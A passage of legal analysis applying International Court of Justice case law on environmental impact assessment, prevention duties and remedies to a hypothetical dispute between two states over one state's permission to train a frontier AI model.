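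Treating procedural and substantive duties as separate helps the neighbouring state. The Court held that meeting the substantive duties does not excuse a state from the procedural ones, so Uruguay could not defend its failure to notify by showing that the river was clean. If the two kinds of duty were not separate, a defendant could more easily argue that the procedure did not matter because the project caused no harm.

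The Court based this reasoning on the river treaty, however. Elsewhere in the judgment it suggested the opposite about general law, saying that a state has not exercised due diligence if it fails to assess works that may seriously affect its neighbour. Brunnée finds the judgment ambiguous for this reason. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the distinction artificial and blame it for ruling out any remedy beyond satisfaction. This criticism is only partly fair, because Argentina had also failed to prove damage and would have struggled to obtain compensation anyway.

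### The due diligence account

The simplest argument for this account is that a diligent government finds out how dangerous an activity is before allowing it. Judge Donoghue took this view in the 2015 road case. In a passage that Brunnée quotes, she wrote that a lack of due diligence while a project is being planned can make a state responsible even if its neighbours suffer no material damage. She saw no use in the Court's distinction between procedural and substantive duties. She also doubted that customary law contained a separate duty to carry out an EIA, and read the Court's 2010 statement on this as a description of what due diligence requires.

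In *Joint dissenting opinion Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, Al-Khasawneh and Simma (2010) made a more cautious argument. They reasoned that because the substantive principles on shared resources are very elastic and often conflict, whether a state followed the procedure becomes an "essential indicator" of whether it met its substantive duties. Proper consultation could have led Uruguay to choose a more suitable site, but without it Argentina faced a fait accompli. They objected that under the majority's approach a procedural breach "would not matter very much" unless someone also proved a substantive one.

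An indicator is a piece of evidence, so this is weaker than Argentina's claim that one breach automatically entails the other. The two judges also did not find that Uruguay had breached its substantive duties. They said they could not assess the evidence, because the Court had neither appointed its own experts nor arranged for the parties' experts to be cross-examined. In a later case, their approach would mainly help a claimant prove a substantive breach, since a court could treat a missing assessment as a reason to doubt a government's assurance that it took care.

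Vinuesa (2010), the judge chosen by Argentina, went further in *Dissenting opinion Judge ad hoc Vinuesa*. He relied on Article 27 of the river treaty, which allows each state to use the water but requires it to follow the treaty's procedures for any use liable to affect the river. He considered this a substantive provision, which Uruguay had broken by skipping the procedures. He also thought Uruguay had breached its substantive duties before the mill opened, by authorising it at a vulnerable site. With proper notice, Argentina and the river commission could have studied whether the water at Fray Bentos was able to disperse and dilute the waste.

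Vinuesa also disagreed with the majority about evidence. Argentina had been unable to take samples at the mill or on the Uruguayan side of the river. He accepted that a procedural breach does not necessarily reverse the burden of proof, but argued that Uruguay should have given the Court the information it had wrongly withheld from Argentina.

Yet Vinuesa reached almost the same result as the majority on remedies. He thought special circumstances justified a guarantee of non-repetition. Uruguay had broken the same duties twice, and its foreign minister had told the Senate in 2003 that referring a mill to the commission would mean giving up powers. But Vinuesa considered an express order redundant, because the judgment already required Uruguay to cooperate through the commission. A finding that the breach was substantive would therefore not guarantee B a stronger remedy. B also has no treaty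 provision like Article 27, so Donoghue's argument from customary law would be more useful to it.

### The independent duty account

Judge Dugard agreed with Donoghue in 2015 that the Court had handled the duty of prevention badly, but drew the opposite conclusion about the EIA. According to Brunnée, he held that customary law requires an assessment wherever there is a risk of transboundary harm, independently of the duty to take diligent steps to prevent that harm. The threshold of risk that triggers the duty to assess is lower than the threshold for deciding whether a project has caused significant harm.

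Dugard worried that if the duty to assess came only from due diligence, a state could wait until the trial, point out that nobody had proved any harm, and argue that it had never owed due diligence. He accused the majority of taking this "backward looking approach". The criticism is less convincing for the road, because the Court judged the road's risk as it stood at the end of 2010. Donoghue's account need not lead to judging in hindsight either, since she was concerned with carelessness at the planning stage.

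Dugard's account still has a practical advantage for a claimant. Due diligence is a broad standard, and A could argue that it met the standard without making an assessment, perhaps by imposing strict security rules on the company and inspecting its work. That would be no defence if A had a separate duty to assess, because A would breach that duty by not making an assessment.

The two accounts are compatible because one omission can breach both a specific duty and a more general one. Brunnée had always assumed that procedural duties were both part of the duty of prevention and independent of it, but the 2015 judgment made her less sure. The international lawyer Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, also describes assessment, notification and consultation as both part of that duty and independent of it.

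### When a state breaches a duty to prevent

The main doctrinal obstacle to the due diligence account is Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Under it, a state that must prevent a given event breaches its duty when the event occurs. If the event is significant harm to B and none occurs, A has not breached the duty, however careless it was.

The ICJ applied the rule in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia. It held that a state must act as soon as it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, but is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The outcomes in 2010 and 2015 are consistent with this rule, because the Court found no significant harm and therefore no breach of the duty to prevent it.

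Supporters of the due diligence account reply that prevention is a duty of conduct. They argue that since harm alone does not prove a breach, the absence of harm should not rule one out. On this view, Article 14(3) covers duties to prevent a specified event, whereas the duty of prevention in environmental law requires care in the face of a risk. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the Court in 2007 also described the prevention of genocide as a duty of conduct, yet required genocide to occur before it would find a breach.

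Brunnée explains the difficulty by distinguishing the duty to take diligent steps to prevent harm, which a state can breach through carelessness alone, from the duty not to cause harm, which it breaches only if harm occurs. In her reading, the Court treated the first duty as procedural and only the second as substantive. She notes that environmental lawyers had commonly thought a procedural breach was enough to breach the duty of prevention.

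Courts had not yet confirmed the lawyers' view by May 2025. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, found no judgment as of that date that a state had violated the duty of prevention where no material harm had occurred. Sulyok still argued that the duty limits what states may do before harm occurs, and applied it to solar radiation modification, a group of proposed techniques for cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Solar radiation modification resembles AI in some ways, since it has no treaty of its own and its side effects, such as a disrupted monsoon, would cross borders.

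The most demanding interpretation Sulyok considers would require states to give up technologies they cannot reconcile with the duty. But the existing bans the article lists, such as those on chemical weapons and ozone-depleting substances, come from treaties. States that wanted to outlaw a technology have generally negotiated a specific rule rather than relying on the general duty.

### The climate opinion on prevention and procedure

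In March 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) what states must do to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences they face if they have caused significant harm to it. The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025 in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*.

The Court applied the duty of prevention to the climate system, rejecting some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm across a border. The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has occurred. The Court also agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This would help B, because A allowed the training despite the experts' warnings.

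The Court described the relation between procedure and prevention in language that suits all three accounts. In paragraph 289 it said that the duty of prevention has substantive elements, such as taking appropriate measures, and procedural elements, such as notifying and consulting, and that states exercise due diligence through both. This is close to the due diligence account. But in the same paragraph it repeated its 2010 statement that states can be required to answer for the two kinds of duty separately, and in paragraph 295 it called them distinct. It also described the EIA requirement for industrial projects as an expression of "a more general rule" that states must assess environmental risks, which suits the independent duty account.

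Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, thinks the Court was trying to move beyond its earlier separation of procedure and substance. She finds that separation unconvincing because states cannot prevent harm without first studying the risk, and she concludes that failing to assess could violate the duty of prevention. The Court repeated that a state has not exercised due diligence if it omits a required EIA, and it held that a state commits a wrongful act if it does not exercise due diligence in preventing harm. Those are the premises for Brunnée's conclusion, but the Court did not draw it, and judges who prefer to keep procedure and substance separate can still rely on paragraph 295.

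Advitiya Pathak, a law student, takes a position in between in *Beyond Bilateral Notification and Consultation* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Pathak argues that the separation holds in some cases but not in others. For instance, when a government grants fossil fuel licences in circumstances that may already be wrongful and consults nobody, the lack of consultation is part of the substantive failure. An AI equivalent might be a government that approves a model it has good reason to think dangerous.

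The opinion may also have loosened the requirement that helped Costa Rica avoid a finding on notification, which was that an EIA must confirm a risk of significant harm before the duty to notify arises. In paragraph 299 the Court said that a state must notify and consult where a planned activity creates such a risk and consultation is necessary to decide how to prevent the harm. It did not repeat there that an EIA must come first, but it cited the 2015 passage that contains this requirement, so the change is uncertain. If later judges adopt the looser version, A could not avoid its duty to notify B by never making an assessment.

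### Responsibility without harm

In paragraph 433 the ICJ said that a state is responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not". Brunnée considers this clarification crucial because the 2010 and 2015 judgments had seemed to require harm before a state could breach the duty of prevention. She thinks harm was never an element of that duty.

Paragraph 433 alone does not settle whether a breach of the duty of prevention requires damage. Under the general law of state responsibility, a breach already required no damage unless the particular duty made damage a condition. Paragraph 409 helps B more. There the Court said that a state is responsible if it fails to take all the measures within its power to prevent significant harm, and it did not add that harm must follow.

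A could reply by citing paragraph 429, where the ICJ described the wrongful conduct as acts or omissions "causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of a state's duties. A could also note that the Court left to future cases the timing of breaches, including the arguments some governments had based on Article 14. The Court had already found that accumulated emissions are causing significant harm, so it did not need to decide what happens when a risk never materialises.

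Brunnée's reading is still the better one, because the Court wrote paragraphs 409 and 433 to explain when a state is responsible, whereas in paragraph 429 it was discussing how to divide responsibility among many emitters. But a defendant can invoke Article 14(3) until the Court deals with it directly.

B can be more confident about the duty to assess. Paragraph 444 gives a failure to conduct EIAs as an example of a wrongful act under customary law. The sentence could mean that this failure breaches the duty of prevention or that it breaches a separate duty, but either reading would support a declaration against A.

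### Cessation and performance without harm

The opinion helps B most on cessation. According to paragraph 445, the duties of cessation and non-repetition apply "irrespective of the existence of harm". The Court did not discuss its 2015 refusal to order cessation for Nicaragua, but paragraph 445 supports reading that refusal narrowly, as an answer to Nicaragua's particular request.

The ICJ also stressed that a state must still perform a duty after breaching it. For example, it said that if a state's national plan for limiting emissions under the Paris Agreement is inadequate, a competent court could order the state to adopt one that complies. By analogy, a court could order A to make the assessment it skipped, which is more than Argentina or Nicaragua obtained. Since the training is over, B's request would be stronger if it covered decisions A has not yet made, such as whether to let the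 company release the model more widely or train a successor.

Cessation may require more than a late assessment. In paragraph 447 the Court said that cessation may require a state to revoke the administrative and other measures that constitute the wrongful act. If A's permission was such a measure, B could ask A to revoke it without claiming restitution. Depending on which account the judges accept, the wrongful act may be the permission itself or only the failure to assess before granting it.

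Guarantees of non-repetition remain exceptional. The Court said that a state could be required to offer them "in appropriate circumstances", but it did not withdraw the presumption of good faith on which it had rejected Argentina's and Costa Rica's requests for such guarantees.

### Duties to the international community

The ICJ held that states owe their climate duties, in particular the customary duty of prevention, to all other states because all share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. An uninjured state can therefore demand cessation and guarantees of non-repetition. It can also demand reparation, but only in the interest of the injured state or of others whom the duty protects. Pathak overlooks this last possibility in saying that the Court limited uninjured states to cessation and non-repetition.

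Foster (2025) reports in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that scholars see this as the first time the Court has acknowledged that any state may invoke responsibility for breaches of duties owed to all. Brunnée goes further and infers that states owe all their harm prevention duties, including the procedural ones, to everyone. This is a natural inference for the climate, since the Court referred broadly to duties "pertaining to the protection of the climate system".

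Extending it to AI would be harder. The hospitals and power grids in the example belong to particular countries and are not a global commons. A third state, C, would have to show that the model threatened an interest common to all states, perhaps because nobody could contain it once it spread. B does not need this argument, because it was itself at risk.

### What the opinion leaves unchanged

Compensation still requires damage and a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and that damage. The ICJ refused to presume causation even for climate change. B has suffered no loss, so it has no claim to compensation under any of the three accounts.

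The Court even said that reparation in general "implies the existence of damage". Read literally, this would rule out satisfaction for B too, since satisfaction is a form of reparation. But the Court had treated its declarations in 2010 and 2015 as satisfaction without proof of material harm, and in 2025 it listed a declaration as a possible form of satisfaction, along with apologies and public acknowledgements. These statements are consistent if damage includes the affront to a state whose rights another state has ignored.

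The burden of proof is also unchanged, with one possible exception. The ICJ said that a state that is outside the climate treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way must itself demonstrate that its policies comply with customary law. Foster wonders whether this reverses the usual burden. Even if it does, B could hardly use it, because there is no comparable group of AI treaties against which to measure A's conduct.

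The opinion is advisory, so B could cite it only as the Court's most recent unanimous view of the law. A would answer that the opinion concerns the environment, and that the Court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" because the scientific evidence of the risk was indisputable. Experts disagree much more about the risks of frontier AI. B could still rely on the general rule that more serious potential harm calls for greater care.

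### States A and B under each account

The table assumes that customary law on prevention extends to AI, that a court has jurisdiction, and that the judges follow the 2025 opinion on cessation.

| | Separation account | Due diligence account | Independent duty account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B must show | A omitted a step the law required | A took too little care, given the risk | A made no assessment although there was a risk when the training began |
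| Breach | Duty to assess, and possibly to notify and consult | Duty of prevention | Duty to assess |
| Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order to assess now | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Permission revoked until A has assessed the risk | Unlikely | Arguable | Unlikely |
| Deletion of the model | No | Very unlikely | No |
| Compensation without loss | No | No | No |

Under the separation account, B would get roughly what Argentina and Nicaragua got, with a better chance of an order to carry out the assessment. The judges would find no breach of the duty of prevention because the model has harmed nobody. They could then refuse to interfere with the permission, as the Court did with the mill.

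The due diligence account removes that reason for refusal. A would have breached the duty of prevention by approving a risky activity without assessing the danger. B could argue that the approval itself was wrongful and that A must revoke it until A has made that assessment. This would also strengthen B's argument that the breach is continuing. Deletion of the model would still be very unlikely, because B has no veto.

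B would take a risk by relying on this account alone. If the judges agreed with Donoghue that customary law contains no separate duty to assess, they would examine A's care as a whole. A could then point to its other precautions, and the judges might decide that these were enough. Under the independent duty account, neither those precautions nor the model's harmless record would matter. B would then have a simpler case, but little prospect of an order against the permission.

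B should therefore plead both breaches. It is most likely to obtain a declaration and an assessment by relying on the independent duty, but its best argument for revoking the permission is the duty of prevention. If B won on prevention and criminals later used the model to attack its hospitals, it would already have established that A failed to take due care. It would then have to prove only its losses and their connection to that failure.

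## What would repair a missed assessment or consultation

Whichever breach B proves, a court must still decide how to repair it. Under the *Chorzów* standard, reparation should restore the situation that would "in all probability" have existed without the unlawful act. That is fairly easy to work out for a seized factory, which the owner would otherwise still have had, but harder for a missed assessment, because nobody knows what the assessment would have led to.

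If A had assessed the model and consulted B, A might have allowed the training unchanged, refused permission, or set conditions such as better protection against theft or safeguards against requests for help with attacking hospitals. The model exists because of the breach only if A would have refused permission. If A would have set conditions, the breach explains only why the model lacks certain safeguards. If A would have changed nothing, B lost only a warning and a chance to object.

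### Undoing the project or redoing the procedure

Article 35 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility defines restitution by comparison with the situation before the wrongful act, which is simpler. The two comparisons often give the same result, but they can differ widely after a procedural breach. There was no mill at Fray Bentos before Uruguay broke its duties, but a mill might still have been built if Uruguay had performed them, perhaps with different equipment or on another stretch of the river.

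Restoring the earlier situation means undoing the project. Alternatively, the state can carry out the missed assessment or consultation late and reconsider its decision in light of the result. A court that orders this does not have to guess what the original procedure would have produced.

The International Court of Justice considered only the first option in the river cases, mainly because of what the claimants requested. Argentina asked it to re-establish the earlier situation "on the ground and in legal terms", and said this meant dismantling the mill. Argentina wanted consultation guaranteed in future, but did not ask Uruguay to reopen the existing permit and consult on it. Nicaragua asked for the area to be restored and later works to be assessed, but not for a new decision on the road already built. The river treaty was also an obstacle for Argentina, because it let Uruguay build once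 the negotiation period had ended.

The Court held that Uruguay must still make Botnia comply with the river commission's standards, so stricter standards could force changes at the mill. But the Court treated this as an existing treaty duty, not as reparation for the missed consultation.

Redoing the procedure also avoids a dispute that the Court did not need to resolve in 2010, over the date for judging whether removing the mill would be a disproportionate burden. Argentina argued for a date no later than when it filed its case, because from then on Uruguay knew that it might have to remove the mill. Uruguay argued for the date of the judgment, when the mill was complete. The later date would favour A, whose company would by then have spent more on the model and gained more customers who relied on it.

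### Review and reconsideration in the consular cases

The ICJ has ordered a state to redo a procedure in cases about foreigners facing the death penalty. Under Article 36 of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, the authorities must tell a detained foreigner without delay that he may have his consulate informed. The consulate may then visit him and arrange a lawyer. This duty is procedural because the authorities can fulfill it and still convict him.

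An Arizona court sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death. Germany learned of the case only in 1992, ten years after their arrest, because nobody had told the brothers of their right to consular help. Germany argued that with timely help their lawyers could have presented evidence about their childhood that would probably have saved them. The United States called this speculation. In its *LaGrand* judgment, the International Court of Justice (2001) held that it was "immaterial" whether the brothers would have sought help, whether Germany would have given it, or whether the verdict would have been different.

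That passage concerns the breach. On the remedy, the Court held that an apology would not be enough if the United States failed to inform other Germans who then received severe penalties. The United States would have to allow "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, but could choose how to do so. The order covered only future cases because Arizona had already executed both brothers.

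Mexico sued while most of its nationals could still benefit. It asked for restitution through annulment of the convictions and sentences of 52 Mexicans on death row in the United States. In *Avena and Others* (2004), the International Court of Justice rejected this request because the violations of international law were the earlier failures to inform and notify, not the convictions themselves. But the Court went beyond a declaration. It held by fourteen votes to one that the appropriate reparation was review and reconsideration of the convictions and sentences, according to a press release from the International Court of Justice (2004).

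Mexico did not have to prove that any verdict would have been different. The International Court of Justice left that question to the American courts, which were to examine in each case whether the breach had caused "actual prejudice" to the defendant. They could leave a conviction in place if they found no prejudice, but they had to give full weight to the breach whatever the outcome. The United States therefore could not rely on a rule that often prevented defendants from raising the breach if they had not done so at trial. Nor could it rely on clemency hearings alone, which the Court found insufficient as then practised.

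The third case concerned Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom a Pakistani military court had sentenced to death for espionage and terrorism. India asked for the decision to be annulled and for Jadhav to be released and given safe passage home. In *Jadhav* (2019), the International Court of Justice refused all three requests for the same reason as in *Avena*, and ordered effective review and reconsideration. Pakistan had accepted that this was the appropriate remedy, but said India could obtain nothing more.

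The International Court of Justice's order in *India v Pakistan* (2019) was stricter than its 2001 order in *LaGrand*. The Court doubted whether Pakistan's civil courts could review a military conviction on this ground, so it required Pakistan to pass legislation if necessary. It also called a continued stay of execution an "indispensable condition" of effective review. Judge Cançado Trindade voted for the judgment but thought this remedy insufficient. His separate opinion treated information about consular help as a human right. The majority had avoided that question since *LaGrand*.

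*Jadhav* also helps show when a missed step is still due. The International Court of Justice held that Pakistan's failure to tell Jadhav his rights and its refusal to let Indian officials see him were continuing breaches. It did not list Pakistan's late notice of the arrest as one, perhaps because India had since learned of the arrest. By the same reasoning, A's failure to notify B might end once B found out about the model, but A's failure to assess the model would continue.

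### A late assessment as the equivalent

The mill judgment cited *Avena* for the principle that reparation must suit the injury and the circumstances. It did not mention that in *Avena* that principle had led to a remedy between annulment and a bare declaration. For the mill, that remedy would have meant reconsidering the permit with Argentina taking part and Uruguay free to confirm, change or withdraw it.

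A late EIA could serve a similar purpose if the authority in charge had power to change the project. Otherwise, it would resemble Costa Rica's later reports on the road, which did not change the decision to build. The consular cases also suggest that the reviewers would have to consider what B could have contributed earlier, and that a discretionary procedure like clemency would probably not be enough.

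The analogy has weaknesses. Article 36 gives rights to detained individuals as well as to their state, and the Court emphasised long detention and severe penalties when it found an apology inadequate. A dispute over a river or a computer network involves neither. Still, the Court described the remedy in *Avena* as redress for the injury to Mexico as well as to its nationals. It based the remedy on the kind of breach and did not decide whether consular rights were human rights.

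A more serious difficulty is that the second paragraph of Article 36 requires domestic law to give full effect to the purposes of consular rights. In *LaGrand*, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached this paragraph by not permitting review of the brothers' convictions. Review was therefore partly an existing treaty obligation, and customary law on prevention has no similar clause. B could answer that in *Avena* the Court ordered review as reparation for failing to inform and notify, and found a separate breach of the second paragraph in only three of the cases.

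The analogy also depends on whether the decision can still be changed. A court can quash a conviction years later, but that is too late for a prisoner who has been executed. A government can require a finished mill to fit new filters or produce less, but it can hardly move the mill to a better site, and the choice of site is one of the most useful things an early EIA can influence. The company will also have spent its money, and the officials who approved the project may be reluctant to admit a mistake. A late EIA is therefore less useful than a timely one, but that is no reason to refuse it if it can still produce some changes.

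The ICJ came close to requiring such a study in its 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo dam, a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over the Danube. The power plant was already operating, and the Court told both states to "look afresh at the effects on the environment" and agree on how much water to release into the old river bed. The Court based this on their continuing duties under a treaty, not on a missed EIA, so the case only partly supports B. But it shows that the Court thought a new study could still be useful after a project was finished.

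### Whether the missed step makes the decision unlawful

In *Avena*, Mexico relied on an earlier judgment in which the International Court of Justice had ordered Belgium to cancel an arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister. The Court distinguished that case because issuing the warrant was itself illegal. It violated the minister's immunity, so the natural remedy was to cancel it. The convictions of Mexican nationals in *Avena* merely followed an illegal omission. B would therefore have a much stronger case for cancelling A's permission if it could show that the permission was itself unlawful. Two other cases help to show when a missed step makes a permission unlawful.

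The first concerns the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean, which Britain administered and Mauritius claimed. On 1 April 2010 Britain created a marine protected area around the islands, according to the press release on the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration (Mauritius v. United Kingdom)* (2015). Mauritius began proceedings the same year. It had an interest in the area regardless of who owned the islands, because Britain had promised in 1965 to protect Mauritian fishing rights there and to return the islands once they were no longer needed for defence.

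The tribunal decided unanimously that Britain breached the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea by creating the protected area, the American Society of International Law (ASIL) reported. The breach was largely procedural. The Convention requires a state using its powers at sea to have due regard to the rights of other states, which in this case meant consulting Mauritius properly and weighing its interests. Britain had consulted much more carefully with the United States, which has a base on one of the islands.

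Due regard was a condition on the power Britain used, so neglecting it made that use unlawful. Yet the tribunal did not annul the protected area, and Mauritius had asked only for declarations. The arbitrators explained that they objected to how Britain had created the area, not to its environmental merits. They said the two governments could now hold the talks they should have held earlier, but did not order them to do so.

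Djibouti obtained less from the ICJ in 2008. It had asked France for the file of an investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died in Djibouti in 1995. A treaty between the two countries let either refuse such a request to protect its essential interests, but required it to give reasons. France refused without giving any. Djibouti argued that France had therefore lost the right to refuse. The Court held that the refusal was lawful because the treaty did not make the right to refuse conditional on giving reasons. It granted only a declaration that France had breached its duty to give reasons. It did not order France to state them because they had since become public.

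Djibouti's position resembles Argentina's more than Mauritius's, because in both Djibouti's and Argentina's cases the ICJ treated the procedural duty as separate from the power to decide. B would prefer the reasoning in *Chagos*. The Prevention Articles give that reasoning some support, because they require a state to base its authorisation of a risky activity on an assessment. B could argue that this requirement is a condition on A's power to permit the training, not a separate duty. A would reply that the International Law Commission also said that failing to take preventive steps does not make the activity itself unlawful. But B's complaint would be about the permission, not the activity.

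### Causation in the genocide judgment

A breach of the duty of prevention would not by itself entitle B to compensation, even if an attack later happened. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica. In 2007, the ICJ found that Serbia had influence over those forces, knew of a serious risk and did nothing to prevent the genocide. The finding of breach did not depend on whether Serbian intervention would have succeeded.

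To award compensation, the Court had to conclude with sufficient certainty that the genocide would in fact have been averted if Serbia had performed its duty. It could not, because nobody had shown that Serbia's influence would have been enough. The Court refused compensation and gave Bosnia a declaration on this point. But it ordered Serbia to hand over genocide suspects to the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a duty Serbia could still perform.

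This test is even harder to meet for a missed assessment. Suppose criminals use the model to attack B's hospitals. B would have to show that an assessment would have revealed the danger, that A would then have changed its decision, and that the change would have stopped the attack. A could defend itself by saying it would have approved the model anyway. A government that never intended to listen would then have a better defence than one that might have been persuaded. The missing assessment would also have been the best evidence of what A could have known.

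One way for a court to reduce this unfairness is to make A prove that an assessment would have changed nothing. The ICJ did something similar in 2022, when it set the compensation that Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Uganda had to show that its failures as an occupying power had not caused a given injury in Ituri, the district it had occupied. The Court also said that the causal test could vary with the rule breached. But A does not control the criminals or B's hospitals in the way that an occupying power controls the territory where the harm happens.

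A court could instead compensate B for a lost chance, as courts in some countries do. If the attack cost B 100 million dollars and there was a 30 per cent chance that an assessment would have prevented it, B would receive 30 million dollars, whereas it would receive nothing under the test in the genocide judgment. The ICJ has not adopted the lost-chance method for failures to prevent harm, and a court would have little basis for choosing the percentage in a case about AI.

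The climate opinion does not remove the problem. In the remedies chapter of *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Tigre, Bönnemann and De Spiegeleir, eds., 2025), Tigre and three co-authors observe that the Court required a causal link but did not specify a test for finding it. They welcome the Court's willingness to accept overall estimates when exact figures are impossible. Such estimates would help B calculate the cost of an attack, but B would first have to connect the attack to A's breach.

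### Deleting, suspending or assessing the model

The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's help. The table compares three orders that B might seek.

| | Deletion of the weights | Suspension of use | Late assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restores | The absence of the model | The chance to decide before further use | B's knowledge of the risk and its chance to influence A |
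| Effect of copies held by others | Largely defeats it | Largely defeats it | Leaves A less to change, but still informs B |
| Effect of published methods | Others can train a similar model | Others can train a similar model | Findings may also apply to similar models |

Deleting the model is equivalent to dismantling the mill. It comes closest to restoring the situation before the breach, but it assumes that A would have refused permission after a proper assessment, which B probably cannot prove. The case for deletion is stronger when the developer wrongfully obtained something it needed to build the model. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum could not have built those models without the pictures, whereas A's company could still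 have trained its model if the assessment had been done.

Deletion can also fail in practice. If the company has published the weights, or thieves have taken them, it can erase only its own copies, and complete restitution would be materially impossible. According to Tigre and colleagues, restitution is more useful for local damage than for diffuse harm to the climate. Similarly, it would be more useful for a model held only on one company's servers than for one that thousands of people have downloaded. Even without a leak, the company's staff would remember how they built the model, so the company could rebuild it by paying for the training again. Deletion would also destroy the model that an assessor needs to examine.

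Suspension keeps the weights available for testing and prevents new harm from the copies that A can control. Its legal basis would be the stay of execution in *Jadhav*, which the Court declared necessary for an effective review. The comparison is imperfect because an execution is irreversible, while a company can resume or end a service. But publishing the weights is practically irreversible, so B has a stronger argument for stopping publication than for shutting down an existing service. A suspension would also have to cover use inside the company. If it applied only to outside customers, the model could still write software or help train its successor.

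A late assessment would give B most of what it lost through the breach. B would learn what the model can do and could argue for safeguards before A decided what to allow next. If the weights had already spread, A could no longer restrict everyone who held them, but B could still use the findings to protect its hospitals. The assessment would come too late to prevent harms during training, such as theft of an unfinished model. It would also be too late to influence what the model was trained on, unless A required the company to retrain it.

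B should therefore ask first for an assessment that can change A's permission, and for a suspension of the riskiest uses until the assessment is finished. If it found a danger that no safeguard could control, A might have to order the model's deletion under its own duty of prevention. That order would be based on what the model can do, so B would not have to prove what A would have decided before training began.

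## Halting a project until assessment and consultation are finished

A standstill duty forbids a state from authorising or beginning an activity while assessment and consultation are under way. It applies before the government decides, whereas a late assessment can at best change a decision already made. Other procedural duties require a state to do something, such as send a notice, and a company could go on building in the meantime. Among procedural duties, only the standstill duty forbids the activity itself, and it ends when the procedure is finished.

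### The standstill in the river treaty

The 1975 river treaty does not expressly ban building during negotiations. It lets a state go ahead if its neighbour raises no objection or does not reply within 180 days. Uruguay accepted that international law requires a state to hold off while it negotiates, but argued that preparatory work was allowed. It had laid the foundations of Botnia's mill during the talks with Argentina, and said this did not prevent the talks from reaching a result. Argentina answered that the work on the foundations, the chimney and the port was already construction.

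In 2010, the International Court of Justice agreed with Argentina that the planning state may not authorise the work, let alone carry it out, while the procedure is running, because otherwise the negotiations would have no purpose. The ban also covered preparatory work, which the Court considered an integral part of building the mills.

This ruling would help B because the ban covers the permit as well as the work, so A would break it by approving a training run even if the company had not yet started the run. B could also argue that the smaller models a company trains to plan a large one are like the foundations of the mill. The comparison is weaker for a new data centre, which the company could use for other models.

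Argentina and Uruguay also disagreed about when the standstill ended. Argentina argued that it lasted until the Court had ruled on the project, and that this gave Argentina no veto because the Court would have the last word. The Court found no such rule in the treaty. The two states had given it power to settle disputes about the treaty, but not to decide whether a mill should go ahead, and neither state had to bring a dispute to it. The planning state may therefore build at its own risk once the negotiation period ends.

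This timetable is awkward for the neighbour, which can take its objection to the Court only once the talks have failed, just as the standstill ends. Argentina sued on 4 May 2006, three months after the standstill expired.

A and B have no such treaty. B could point out that the Court called the treaty's rule consistent with general international law and based it partly on good faith, and that Uruguay had accepted a general duty to hold off. This would be a good argument, but B would have no direct precedent, because the Court was interpreting a treaty and did not have to decide what customary law alone would require.

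### How long the standstill lasts

How much a standstill restrains a project depends on how long it lasts. The river treaty's periods of 30, 180 and 180 days total 390 days if each runs in full and the next starts immediately. If the commission sees no danger, the wait is at most 30 days.

If Uruguay had informed the commission about Botnia's mill on 16 November 2004, the day the commission asked for documents, and every period had run in full, the standstill would have ended on 11 December 2005. Uruguay authorised the first work on 12 April 2005, so obeying the rule would have delayed the start by about eight months. Argentina would have had that time to argue for another site or better equipment, but Uruguay could still have approved the same mill afterwards.

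The International Law Commission's Prevention Articles set looser rules (Centre for International Law, *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2001).

| | 1975 river treaty | 2001 Prevention Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds Argentina and Uruguay | Not a treaty |
| What triggers notice to the neighbour | The commission finds possible significant damage, or cannot decide | An assessment indicates a risk of significant harm |
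| Time for the neighbour to reply | 180 days, which the commission may extend | Up to six months |
| Time for talks | 180 days | A reasonable period that the states agree at the start |
| Ban on authorising the activity | Until the procedure ends | Expressly, only until the neighbour replies |
| If the talks fail | The state may build at its own risk | The state may authorise the activity but must take the neighbour's interests into account |

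Under Article 8 of the Prevention Articles, the state of origin, A, may not decide on authorisation until its neighbour, B, has replied or six months have passed. If B replied within a week, the express ban would end then. Article 9 requires talks if either state asks for them, but does not expressly forbid A to authorise the activity while they last. B could argue that a ban is implied, because Article 9 deals with a decision to authorise the activity after talks have failed. A would reply that the Commission expected some consultations to happen while an activity was already running. The two states could also disagree about when a "reasonable" period for talks had ended.

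Articles 6 and 7 also impose a standstill, because a state must base its authorisation on an assessment. State A could not lawfully permit the training until the assessment was finished, however long it took. But the six-month ban in Article 8 begins only after an assessment has indicated a risk, and it never began because A made no assessment.

Article 11 covers a state that, like B, has received no notice. If B has reasonable grounds to fear significant harm, it can ask A for notification and must document its reasons. A must then notify B or explain in writing why it need not. If B is not satisfied, it can demand consultations. During these, if B asks, A must take feasible measures to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable period. B could therefore request a pause even after the training had begun.

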